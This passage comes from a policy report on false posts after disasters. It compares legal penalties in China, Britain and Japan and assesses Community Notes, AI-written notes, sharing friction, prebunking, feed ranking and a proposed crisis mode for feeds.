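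Suspicion soon turned to Russia. A website called Channel3Now, which looked like an American television station's, had published the name, and its YouTube channel had once carried videos in Russian. The BBC traced people connected with the site to Pakistan and North America. One of them, who called himself Kevin, said the site published crime stories to make money. He said the operators had bought an old Russian channel about car rallies and renamed it, and that publishing the false name had been a mistake. The BBC found no evidence that the Russian state was behind the site.

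Part of this account comes from people who had reason to play down what they had done. But it explains the Russian videos at least as well as a Kremlin plot does, and many people run sites for advertising income. The false name had also appeared on X before Channel3Now published it. Closing the site, or proving that Moscow owned it, would have left thousands of British posts in place.

The site's location also made prosecution difficult. In August 2024 Pakistani investigators arrested a web developer in Lahore over the article and accused him of cyberterrorism. A court released him later that month for lack of evidence.

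### The false communications offense

Britain had a new offense available, which had come into force in January 2024 as part of the Online Safety Act. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits it by sending a message if all of the following are true:

- the message contains information that the sender knows to be false;
- the sender intends it to cause psychological or physical harm that is more than trivial to people likely to see it;
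- the sender has no reasonable excuse.

Recognized news publishers are exempt. The government's law reform advisers had recommended such a test because older law also covered false messages sent merely to annoy people.

Requiring proof that a poster knew the content was false protects most people who share it sincerely, but it also makes cases hard to prove. In August 2024 police in Cheshire arrested a 55-year-old businesswoman who had been early to post the false name for the Southport attacker. Her post included the words "if this is true", and she said she had copied the name from someone else. In September the police dropped the case for insufficient evidence. They did not explain further, but her wording would have given a court good reason to doubt that she knew the name was false. The person who invented the name would have been a better target, but nobody seems to have identified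 them.

The offense is easier to prove against people who lie about themselves, because they can hardly claim they didn't know the story was false. That same August, a man in Derby pretended on a TikTok livestream that far-right rioters were chasing him. He pleaded guilty and received three months in prison. Some of the longest sentences for posts about the riots were for stirring up racial hatred, for which prosecutors don't have to prove that anything was false.

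The requirement to intend harm to people leaves another gap. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake, an AI-generated picture circulated that appeared to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains to check the bridge, delaying dozens of services, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025). Even if police found the maker, train delays are not psychological or physical harm. Prosecutors would have to show that the maker meant to frighten people badly, or use a different offense.

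A parliamentary committee on science and technology examined the riots and concluded in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act, even if fully in force, would have made little difference to the misleading content of the previous summer. The committee mostly blamed platforms whose income depends on engagement and paid much less attention to individual posters. It called for platforms to reduce the reach of content that fact-checkers had found misleading, for new oversight of online advertising, and for clear legal duties for generative AI services.

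The government replied that autumn and rejected several of the main proposals. It said the Act already covered AI-generated content on the services it regulates, and it did not commit to new legislation on generative AI or advertising. It also refused to publish a yearly report on online misinformation, saying this could hinder its work against misinformation. The committee's diagnosis fits the Southport case well, because the people who posted the name had different motives, but X's feed and the advertising market rewarded all of them. In October 2026, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues still described Britain's libel laws and broadcasting rules as largely ineffective against such content.

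### Japan: one arrest and a law for platforms

After the Noto earthquake of 1 January 2024, a man in Saitama, near Tokyo, posted on X that he was trapped in a collapsed building in the city of Wajima. Police went to look for him. In July they arrested him, aged 25, on suspicion of obstructing their work by deception, an offense with a maximum penalty of three years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that somebody used deception and that it got in the way of someone's work, but they don't have to show that the post alarmed the public.

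That suits a false call for help very well, because the sender knows whether he is under a building and the police know where their officers went. It does not suit the far more common claim that the earthquake was man-made, because that claim sent no rescuers to a particular address and many posters may have believed it. Japanese police also could not easily reach the people in other countries who copied rescue requests to make money.

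One arrest after nearly seven months is also a small number compared with the roughly 100 false calls for help that Torizawa's team found in its sample from the first day, even if many of those were copies.

Japan has since put more responsibility on platforms. A law in force since April 2025, usually called the Information Distribution Platform Act, applies to the largest services, including X, YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. They have to offer a clear way to request removal, employ people who understand Japanese law and conditions, and normally tell complainants their decision within a week. They also have to publish their rules for removing posts and report on how they apply them. The government can order a platform to comply and seek a fine of up to 100 million yen if the platform does not.

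These duties help someone whose name or photograph a stranger has attached to a crime, but they help much less after an earthquake. The one-week deadline applies only to content that violates a person's rights, such as defamation or a breach of privacy. A made-up call for help from an invented address violates nobody's rights in that sense, and the law does not require platforms to remove a post just because it is false. A week is also far too long for a rescue request.

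The law also doesn't require platforms to stop paying for false posts during a disaster. In 2024, a panel of experts at the communications ministry suggested suspending these payments, among other measures. That would affect overseas copiers whom the police can't arrest, if the platform was paying them.

### Whether penalties deter

The three countries punish different conduct, which partly explains how their results differ.

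| | China | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must prove | A deliberate act, though police have punished hearsay | Knowledge that the message was false, and intent to harm | Deception that obstructed someone's work |
| Speed in one case | About two days to detention | About ten days to an arrest that led to no charge | Nearly seven months to an arrest |
| Posters abroad | Mostly out of reach | Dependent on foreign police | Mostly out of reach |
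| Risk to honest sharers | High | Low | Low |

Evidence on deterrence is poor everywhere. On 23 May 2026, less than a month after the Zhangjiajie bridge video, a user surnamed Zhu published an AI-written article falsely claiming that tourists had been stuck for an hour in a cliff elevator in the same area. The police detained Zhu as well, and criticized Zhu for failing to learn from Ma's case. Another offense doesn't prove that the penalties failed, because nobody can count the people they deterred. A growing list of cases doesn't prove much either, since better AI tools and more active police would both lengthen it.

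Japan allows a comparison over a slightly longer period. In 2016, police arrested a man for posting, just after the Kumamoto earthquake, that a lion had escaped from the zoo. The arrest made national news but did not prevent the increase in false calls for help after the Noto earthquake. However, X's payments may have outweighed any deterrent effect, and many of the people abroad who copied the calls had probably never heard of the arrest.

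Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. If British police had pursued 50 of the 18,000 accounts that mentioned the false Southport name, each would have faced about a 0.3 percent chance of investigation. The police could raise that chance only by investigating far more people, most of whom had believed the name, repeated it as a question or denied it. People who believe what they share don't expect to be breaking the law, so they don't fear a penalty. Penalties are more likely to deter people who know they are lying, live in the country and have something to lose. The man in Saitama met all three conditions, as did Ma if the police account is right.

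A narrow offense of faking an emergency would cover both of them without threatening the neighbors in Pengshui. It could require that the person invented the emergency or knew that someone else had, and that the post was likely to send rescuers to the wrong place or make people flee. It would also cover the Lancaster bridge picture if the law counted stopping trains for a safety check as a harm. The offense would cover only a small part of the false content after a disaster, but that part includes fake calls for help that divert rescuers from people who are trapped.

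## Corrections and delays that ignore who posted: Community Notes, friction and feed ranking

Platforms can act on a false disaster post much sooner than the police can if they ignore who posted it. They can attach a correction, add a small step before users can repost it, or show it to fewer people. X relies mainly on Community Notes, which are corrections that its users write and rate. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar programs.

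### How X chooses which notes to show

Members of the program propose notes, and other members rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's algorithm favors notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. If it showed the notes with the highest average rating instead, a large political faction could promote its own notes and suppress everyone else's.

The algorithm converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and explains each one as a sum of four terms, according to *Community Notes by X*. *Understanding Birdwatch*, which uses the program's original name, gives the formula:

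rᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here rᵤₙ is the model's predicted rating of note n by user u. μ is the general level of ratings across the program, and iᵤ is how generously this user tends to rate. The user's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal to people regardless of their viewpoint.

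The algorithm looks for the values that best fit the ratings people have already given, so nobody has to declare a viewpoint. It penalizes extreme values so that a few enthusiastic raters can't get a note shown on their own. X's published rules have set the main threshold for showing a note at an iₙ of about 0.4.

As an invented example, suppose raters fall into two groups with viewpoints of +1 and −1, μ is 0.3, and everyone is equally generous, so iᵤ is 0. Note A says that a flood video is two years old, and both groups give it 0.8 on average. The model can explain this with an iₙ of 0.5 and no slant, because 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Note B says that the government let people drown. One group gives it 1 and the other gives it 0.2, which fits an iₙ of 0.3 and a slant of 0.4:

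0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2

Only note A passes the threshold. Now suppose 90 of note B's 100 raters come from the group that likes it. Its average rating is 0.92, higher than note A's, but its iₙ is still 0.3 (ignoring the penalty), so X doesn't show it.

This method suits a lot of disaster content. People of any politics can agree that a video shows a demolition in Turkey and not an earthquake in Venezuela, but they are much less likely to agree on whether FEMA is withholding aid from Republicans. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) examined the 25 suggested notes with the most votes in their material on the 2024 US election. They judged 11 accurate and necessary, and X had shown two. The problem continued in the 2026 midterms, when X failed to flag the vast majority of the false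 claims in a study covered by eNCA (*X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

Organized groups can also interfere with the ratings. An influencer claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured, then asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down the note correcting the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues found that within an hour the note had received a surge of "unhelpful" ratings and disappeared.

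A note normally applies to a single post, so if 500 strangers post the same flood clip, 500 posts need a correction. X partly solved this in 2023 by letting contributors write notes about an image or video, which then appear on other posts with matching media. Editing the clip may prevent a match, and these notes don't help with a rumor that people retell in their own words.

### What AI-written notes have changed

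Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes, but people still rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes X shows each day has since risen by 86 percent. The researchers work on Community Notes for X's parent company and built its most productive AI writer, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 52 percent of the notes that X showed, though its notes received only 22 percent of the ratings. Among posts with a visible note, 42 percent had no note from a human, so many of them might otherwise have had no correction.

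The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok to draft notes, and other programs then reject the weaker drafts. One check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited source. If a note says a video is old, the source must contain that exact video. This is a good rule for recycled disaster footage, and it might have prevented some of Grok's mistakes about pictures from Bondi Beach.

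Outsiders took some time to discover how many AI-written Community Notes came from X itself. In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written half of all visible notes, and described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with two Indicator journalists, reported that X ran six accounts that had written 55 percent of the previous month's visible notes. The program was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from X, but X now drafts more than half of the corrections readers see. Human raters can still reject anything X's software writes.

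AI has done less to make notes arrive quickly. On posts where the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed a note, the Community Writer came first 60 percent of the time. But a note effectively needs at least ten ratings from volunteers before X will show it. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that in the first seven months, X showed 18.0 percent of AI-written notes and 8.9 percent of human ones. Among notes that got a verdict, the verdict took a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. According to DiResta, 88 percent of all notes are stuck without a verdict, waiting for ratings, and that share has been fairly stable for three years.

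Posts can also reach the AI writers late, because X selects them partly by how many users have asked for a note or questioned the post. Even in the broadest selection, the median post was about three hours old when it reached them, although a tenth arrived within nine minutes. Adding six hours for ratings suggests a typical correction could easily take nine hours.

In the first hours of a disaster, there may also be nothing reliable to cite. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) built an AI note writer that often could not open government websites because they block bots. When something suspicious has just happened, somebody on the scene has to find out what it was. Election officials are too busy to update a website for every rumor, and emergency officials are even busier after an earthquake.

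An AI writer can also start a rumor. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that one AI-written note about the "No Kings" protests contained a false claim, and that people shared screenshots of it before raters had finished assessing it. The rating system worked as designed, since it had not yet approved the note, but people who saw the screenshots were still exposed to the claim.

### How AI fakes differ from other misleading posts

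Community Notes also provides one of the few large datasets on AI fakes. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied posts that received a visible note calling them misleading between January 2023 and January 2025. The original version covered 91,452 posts, and the revised version covers 82,076. A language model classified 6,024 posts in the revised set, or 7.3 percent, as containing AI-made content, based on their notes.

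These posts were more often about entertainment and somewhat more positive than the other misleading posts. About 87 percent included an image or video, compared with 70 percent of the others. They tended to come from newer accounts with fewer followers, so a platform that watches only large or notorious accounts would miss many of them.

In the analysis of 91,452 posts, AI posts also spread further than other misleading posts. They received about 11 percent more reposts, 34 percent more likes and 10 percent more views, after adjusting for account size and other differences. The gap in likes is much larger than the gap in views, which could mean people enjoyed the AI posts more than they were persuaded by them.

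The finding on believability is less clear. Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that AI posts were less believable and less harmful than other misleading posts. But in an earlier sample of 3,000 posts, 45 percent of the AI posts and 42 percent of the others were rated highly believable, while 32 and 30 percent were rated low, so larger shares of the AI posts fell at both ends of the scale. A language model gave these ratings. Human coders mostly agreed with it when comparing pairs of posts, but nobody asked the people who had seen the posts whether they believed them.

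The data include only posts that attracted enough raters for X to show a note. AI fakes from small accounts would rarely qualify if few people saw them, so the data could make fakes from these accounts look more viral than they usually are. The data also don't separate disasters from other subjects.

### What a note does, and when it arrives

Notes slow a post's spread once they appear. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 237,000 posts that users had shared over 431 million times. They compared changes in reposting after a note became visible with changes on other posts, and estimated that a note reduced further spread by 62.0 percent and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. The University of Giessen gives slightly lower figures from an updated version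 of the paper, including a 61.2 percent reduction in spread. Another study, which Miller and colleagues cite, found a 46 percent drop in reposts.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites an apparently contradictory analysis by some of the same researchers, which found that Twitter's introduction of the program had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results can be right if a note works well on the post it is attached to but most misleading posts get no note, or get one too late.

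Receiving a note doesn't seem to reduce a user's later misleading posts, either, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), although corrected accounts did receive fewer replies in the following week. This may matter little after a disaster, since many people who post a false claim will never post another one on the subject.

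In the best measurement from a disaster, De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The posts had more than 111 million views in total, but only five had a visible note, and the median delay was 46 hours. About half of the others had suggested notes that never got enough approval. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, the researchers similarly found notes on just over 20 percent of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity.

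These samples are small, and a median based on five notes could easily have been very different. The hurricane posts were also unusually political. Across all the English-language posts with notes that the researchers could match, the median delay was 15.6 hours. Their data end in March 2025, before AI writers joined, so the typical delay may now be shorter.

### Why a few hours matter

Suppose the number of new views a post receives halves every two hours. The share of its eventual views still to come after t hours is

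2^(−t/2)

A note that appears after four hours can reach at most 25 percent of a post's eventual views. After 15 hours, the limit is 0.55 percent. By this calculation, a typical note in 2024 appeared too late to reach more than a tiny share of views.

Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, writes that the median half-life of engagement on viral posts can be under two hours. The likely source is *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023), which tracked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets and measured how long each took to reach half of its 24-hour total. The median was 79.5 minutes and the mean 131.6 minutes, so two hours is reasonable for an ordinary tweet. But the tweets were from January 2023 and most had very few views, and a viral disaster video may keep drawing an audience for much longer.

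Pfeffer and colleagues also found that new views do not keep halving at a constant rate. They drop steeply at first and then more and more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t. The total then follows a logarithmic curve. If half of the first day's views arrive within two hours, the share that has arrived after m minutes is

ln(1 + m/12) / ln(121)

The table compares the two assumptions. The last column is based on the slower decline and on the assumption that a note cuts later views by 61 percent, the same percentage by which it cuts reposts.

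| Note appears after | Views still to come, constant halving | First-day views still to come, slower decline | First-day views the note prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 37% | 22% |
| 6 hours | 13% | 28% | 17% |
| 15 hours | 0.55% | 10% | 6% |

Assuming constant halving therefore makes late notes look less useful than they are, but the conclusion about speed holds under both assumptions. Getting a note out in four hours instead of 15 prevents nearly four times as many views. Even a note that takes 46 hours can still help, because about a third of the tweets in an earlier sample gained more than 10 percent in views between the first and third days. A corrected clip is also easier to recognize when somebody attaches it to the next hurricane.

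### Friction and accuracy prompts

Friction can work from the first minute because nobody has to check whether a post is true. In October 2020, before the US election, Twitter began inviting people to add a comment before reposting, though they could leave it blank. Twitter reported that simple reposts fell by 23 percent and posts with comments rose by 26 percent, for a total drop in sharing of 20 percent. It had also hoped that people would think more about what they shared. Twitter concluded that they mostly hadn't, since 45 percent of the extra comments were single-word affirmations, and removed the step in December.

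For use in disasters, that was a partial success. The extra step reduced sharing by a fifth, but it applied to true posts as well as false ones.

In 2021, TikTok tried a more selective approach with videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but could not confirm. It displayed a warning on these videos and asked people who tried to share them whether they were sure. In TikTok's tests, sharing fell by 24 percent and likes by 7 percent. This approach suits claims that fact-checkers have noticed but can't yet settle, such as the number of people missing in Venezuela.

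Friction is also one of the few measures that can work in private messages. In April 2020 WhatsApp limited forwarding to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a long chain of forwards. It soon reported a 70 percent drop in such messages. WhatsApp cannot read the messages, so the rule applied equally to jokes, prayers and rumors. The rule could have slowed the voice messages about a tsunami in La Guaira, but people could still have forwarded them to one large group after another. The same limit would also have applied to a true warning.

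An accuracy prompt is a type of friction that asks people to think about truth, for example by having them judge whether an unrelated headline is accurate. Pennycook and Rand combined 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants in total, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022). The prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10 percent relative to a control group. If 30 of 100 people would have shared a false headline without a prompt, about 27 still would with one. In 2021, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden had repeated one of the experiments and found a smaller effect than the original.

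Accuracy prompts help people use knowledge they already have. Someone in Ohio may realize on reflection that a shark in a hotel pool is unlikely, but someone on a dark street in La Guaira can't work out by reflection whether the sea is drawing back. The prompts are therefore probably better suited to distant viewers, who make up most of the audience for many disaster fakes, than to people in danger.

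### Advance warnings about common fakes

Fakes are similar enough from one disaster to the next that agencies can warn people about them in advance, which researchers call prebunking. Beaty suggests doing this before each hurricane or wildfire season, with examples such as exaggerated damage footage and forged official warnings.

In the largest field test, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran short video advertisements about manipulation techniques on YouTube. About 22,000 users answered a single test question within roughly a day. Those who had seen a video recognized the technique about 5 percent more often than those who hadn't. The gain is small, but advertisements are cheap and can reach millions of people. The videos covered techniques such as emotional language and false choices,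 so the result may not carry over to recycled flood footage. The test also didn't show whether the effect would last through a hurricane season.

Warnings can also make people more suspicious in general. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed experiments on online games that teach people about misinformation. They concluded that players mostly became more willing to call any item false, without getting better at telling true from false. That would be harmful after an earthquake, when some users already dismiss real calls for help as hoaxes. Specific advice seems safer. "People will post old footage of other storms, so look for a date" gives readers something to check, while "beware of fake videos" doesn't help them tell fake videos from real ones. Local agencies could also explain in advance what a genuine alert looks like and where it will appear.

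### Lower ranking for unverified posts

A platform can also leave a post up and show it to fewer people. Facebook told its fact-checking partners in 2017 that a false rating reduced a post's later views by 80 percent. That is stronger than the effect of a Community Note, but Facebook said the process typically took more than three days. Under the assumptions in the table, nearly all of the audience would already have seen the post by then.

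Ranking can work faster if the platform acts on a signal it already has instead of waiting for a verdict. After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily changed its feed to limit false claims of fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources dropped by about a quarter during the emergency changes. Other things also changed after the election, so the feed changes may not account for the whole drop. The episode is still useful evidence that a large platform can adjust its whole feed within days and reverse the change later.

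Facebook's signal was largely the quality of the news site behind a link, but most disaster fakes don't link to news sites. The person who posted a fake elephant rescue with a request for prayers has no source rating, and neither does someone filming a real flood from a roof, so a rule that demotes every unverified post demotes both. X's paid check marks don't help either, as the Noto earthquake showed.

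Removing ranking wouldn't clearly help. In an experiment by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), Facebook users whose feeds showed the newest posts first saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the ordinary feed. However, Facebook's emergency changes were in force for part of the experiment, and they reduced the amount of such content in the ordinary feed.

### Combining modest measures

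A measure that reduces sharing by 10 or 20 percent sounds weak, but each repost also creates the audience for further reposts. In a simple model, each share of a post leads on average to R further shares, with R below 1. One original post then produces a total of

1 / (1 − R)

shares, including itself. If R is 0.9, the total is 10. Friction that cuts resharing by 20 percent lowers R to 0.72 and the total to about 3.6, a drop of 64 percent. If R is only 0.3, the same friction lowers the total from 1.43 to 1.32, a drop of 8 percent. The obstacle therefore affects widely shared posts far more than those that stay among a few friends.

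Real posts don't spread this neatly. Thirty accounts drew most of the reposts of the fake Sandy pictures, so much of the spread came directly from a few large audiences rather than through long chains of reposts. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy, Starbird and colleagues built a more realistic model in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022). In their model, the number of new posts at any moment depends on how many followers recent posters had, and interest fades over time. They fitted it to 10.5 million tweets about false stories from the 2020 US election, then simulated the effects of various measures.

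Researchers tested removing posts, limiting the spread of fast-growing stories, nudging people to share less, and banning accounts that repeatedly spread false stories. Each measure alone had to be very strict to make a large difference, but a combination of moderate versions reduced total engagement by about half. The combination works partly because the measures take effect at different times. A nudge can reduce sharing in the first hour, when removal is usually impossible, and removal can later stop a story that keeps spreading despite the nudge.

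Only the bans in this combination depend on the account, and they require a record of its past posts, not a name or a motive. They probably contributed more in an election than they would after an earthquake, because the same influencers pushed one fraud story after another for months. The estimate of about half comes from a simulation that assumes Twitter could recognize the false stories and doesn't count how the same measures would affect true ones.

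### A crisis mode for feeds

Beaty proposes a "crisis mode" that would activate several of these measures as soon as a disaster begins. Beaty's example is the tsunami alert around the Pacific on 29 July 2025, when AI videos of giant waves drew millions of views and Grok wrongly told people that the alerts had been canceled. In crisis mode, a platform would limit how fast posts with hazard keywords could spread in the affected region, place official alerts at the top of search results and feeds, and require an extra click to repost unverified content. It would also suspend payments for such posts.

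These measures suit unorchestrated content well because the platform can apply them without knowing whether a clip came from a hobbyist, a paid poster or a government, and they take effect while most of the views are still to come. The evidence for the individual measures is fairly good, though most of it comes from politics and ordinary news.

The main objection is that crisis mode would also slow true reports from witnesses. In Chile in 2010, it would probably have held back the first tweets about the tsunami while placing the mistaken official information above them. Beaty recognizes that real-time posts help responders find stranded people, and wants to slow the worst content while promoting the channels that help. But at the start of a disaster, a platform often can't tell harmful content from helpful channels.

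The platform could partly address this problem by slowing reposts but not original posts. A witness could still publish immediately, and neighbors and rescuers could still find the post by searching. In the simple model above, a post with a low R loses 8 percent of its shares, so someone who needs help from people nearby would lose little. But a true tsunami warning has to travel fast and far, so it would lose as much as a fake one. The platform could exempt posts from inside the affected area, although people can fake their location and some of the most harmful rumors start there, as in La Guaira.

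A viewer in Australia who waits an extra hour for a genuine video of a flood in Nepal loses almost nothing, but the same delay could kill someone downstream. This suggests applying friction mainly to people far from the disaster and leaving local feeds mostly unchanged, except for official alerts at the top. This approach would do little against a local rumor like the one in La Guaira, but it would reduce the millions of views that fakes get from distant audiences, along with much of the money and attention that reward people for posting them.

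Ranking official alerts higher is also risky, because some governments use disasters to protect themselves. In Venezuela, a crisis mode that promoted all official posts would have promoted posts stamped "FAKE" on the word of a single rescue worker. In China, it could have helped hide complaints about the response in Tibet. A platform could promote only hazard alerts from technical agencies, such as seismological institutes and weather services, which would exclude officials' denials of criticism. Those agencies can be wrong too, so their alerts should appear beside witnesses' reports and not replace them.

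Somebody also has to decide when the mode starts and ends. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission require the largest platforms to take special measures in a crisis for up to three months. But the Commission first needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators, which is far too slow for an earthquake. For natural hazards, platforms could agree on automatic triggers, such as a shock above a certain magnitude near a populated area, and have the mode expire after a day or two unless they publish a reason to extend it. Shootings have no comparable automatic trigger, so a person would have to decide, possibly under political pressure.

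A platform could settle some of this by experiment. At the start of the next several disasters, it could require an extra click before reposting for some randomly chosen users far from the disaster, but not others. Once fact-checkers knew which claims were true, it could compare how many people each true and false report had reached, and after how many hours. It could also publish how long confirmed calls for help took to reach rescuers, which is the figure its critics most need.
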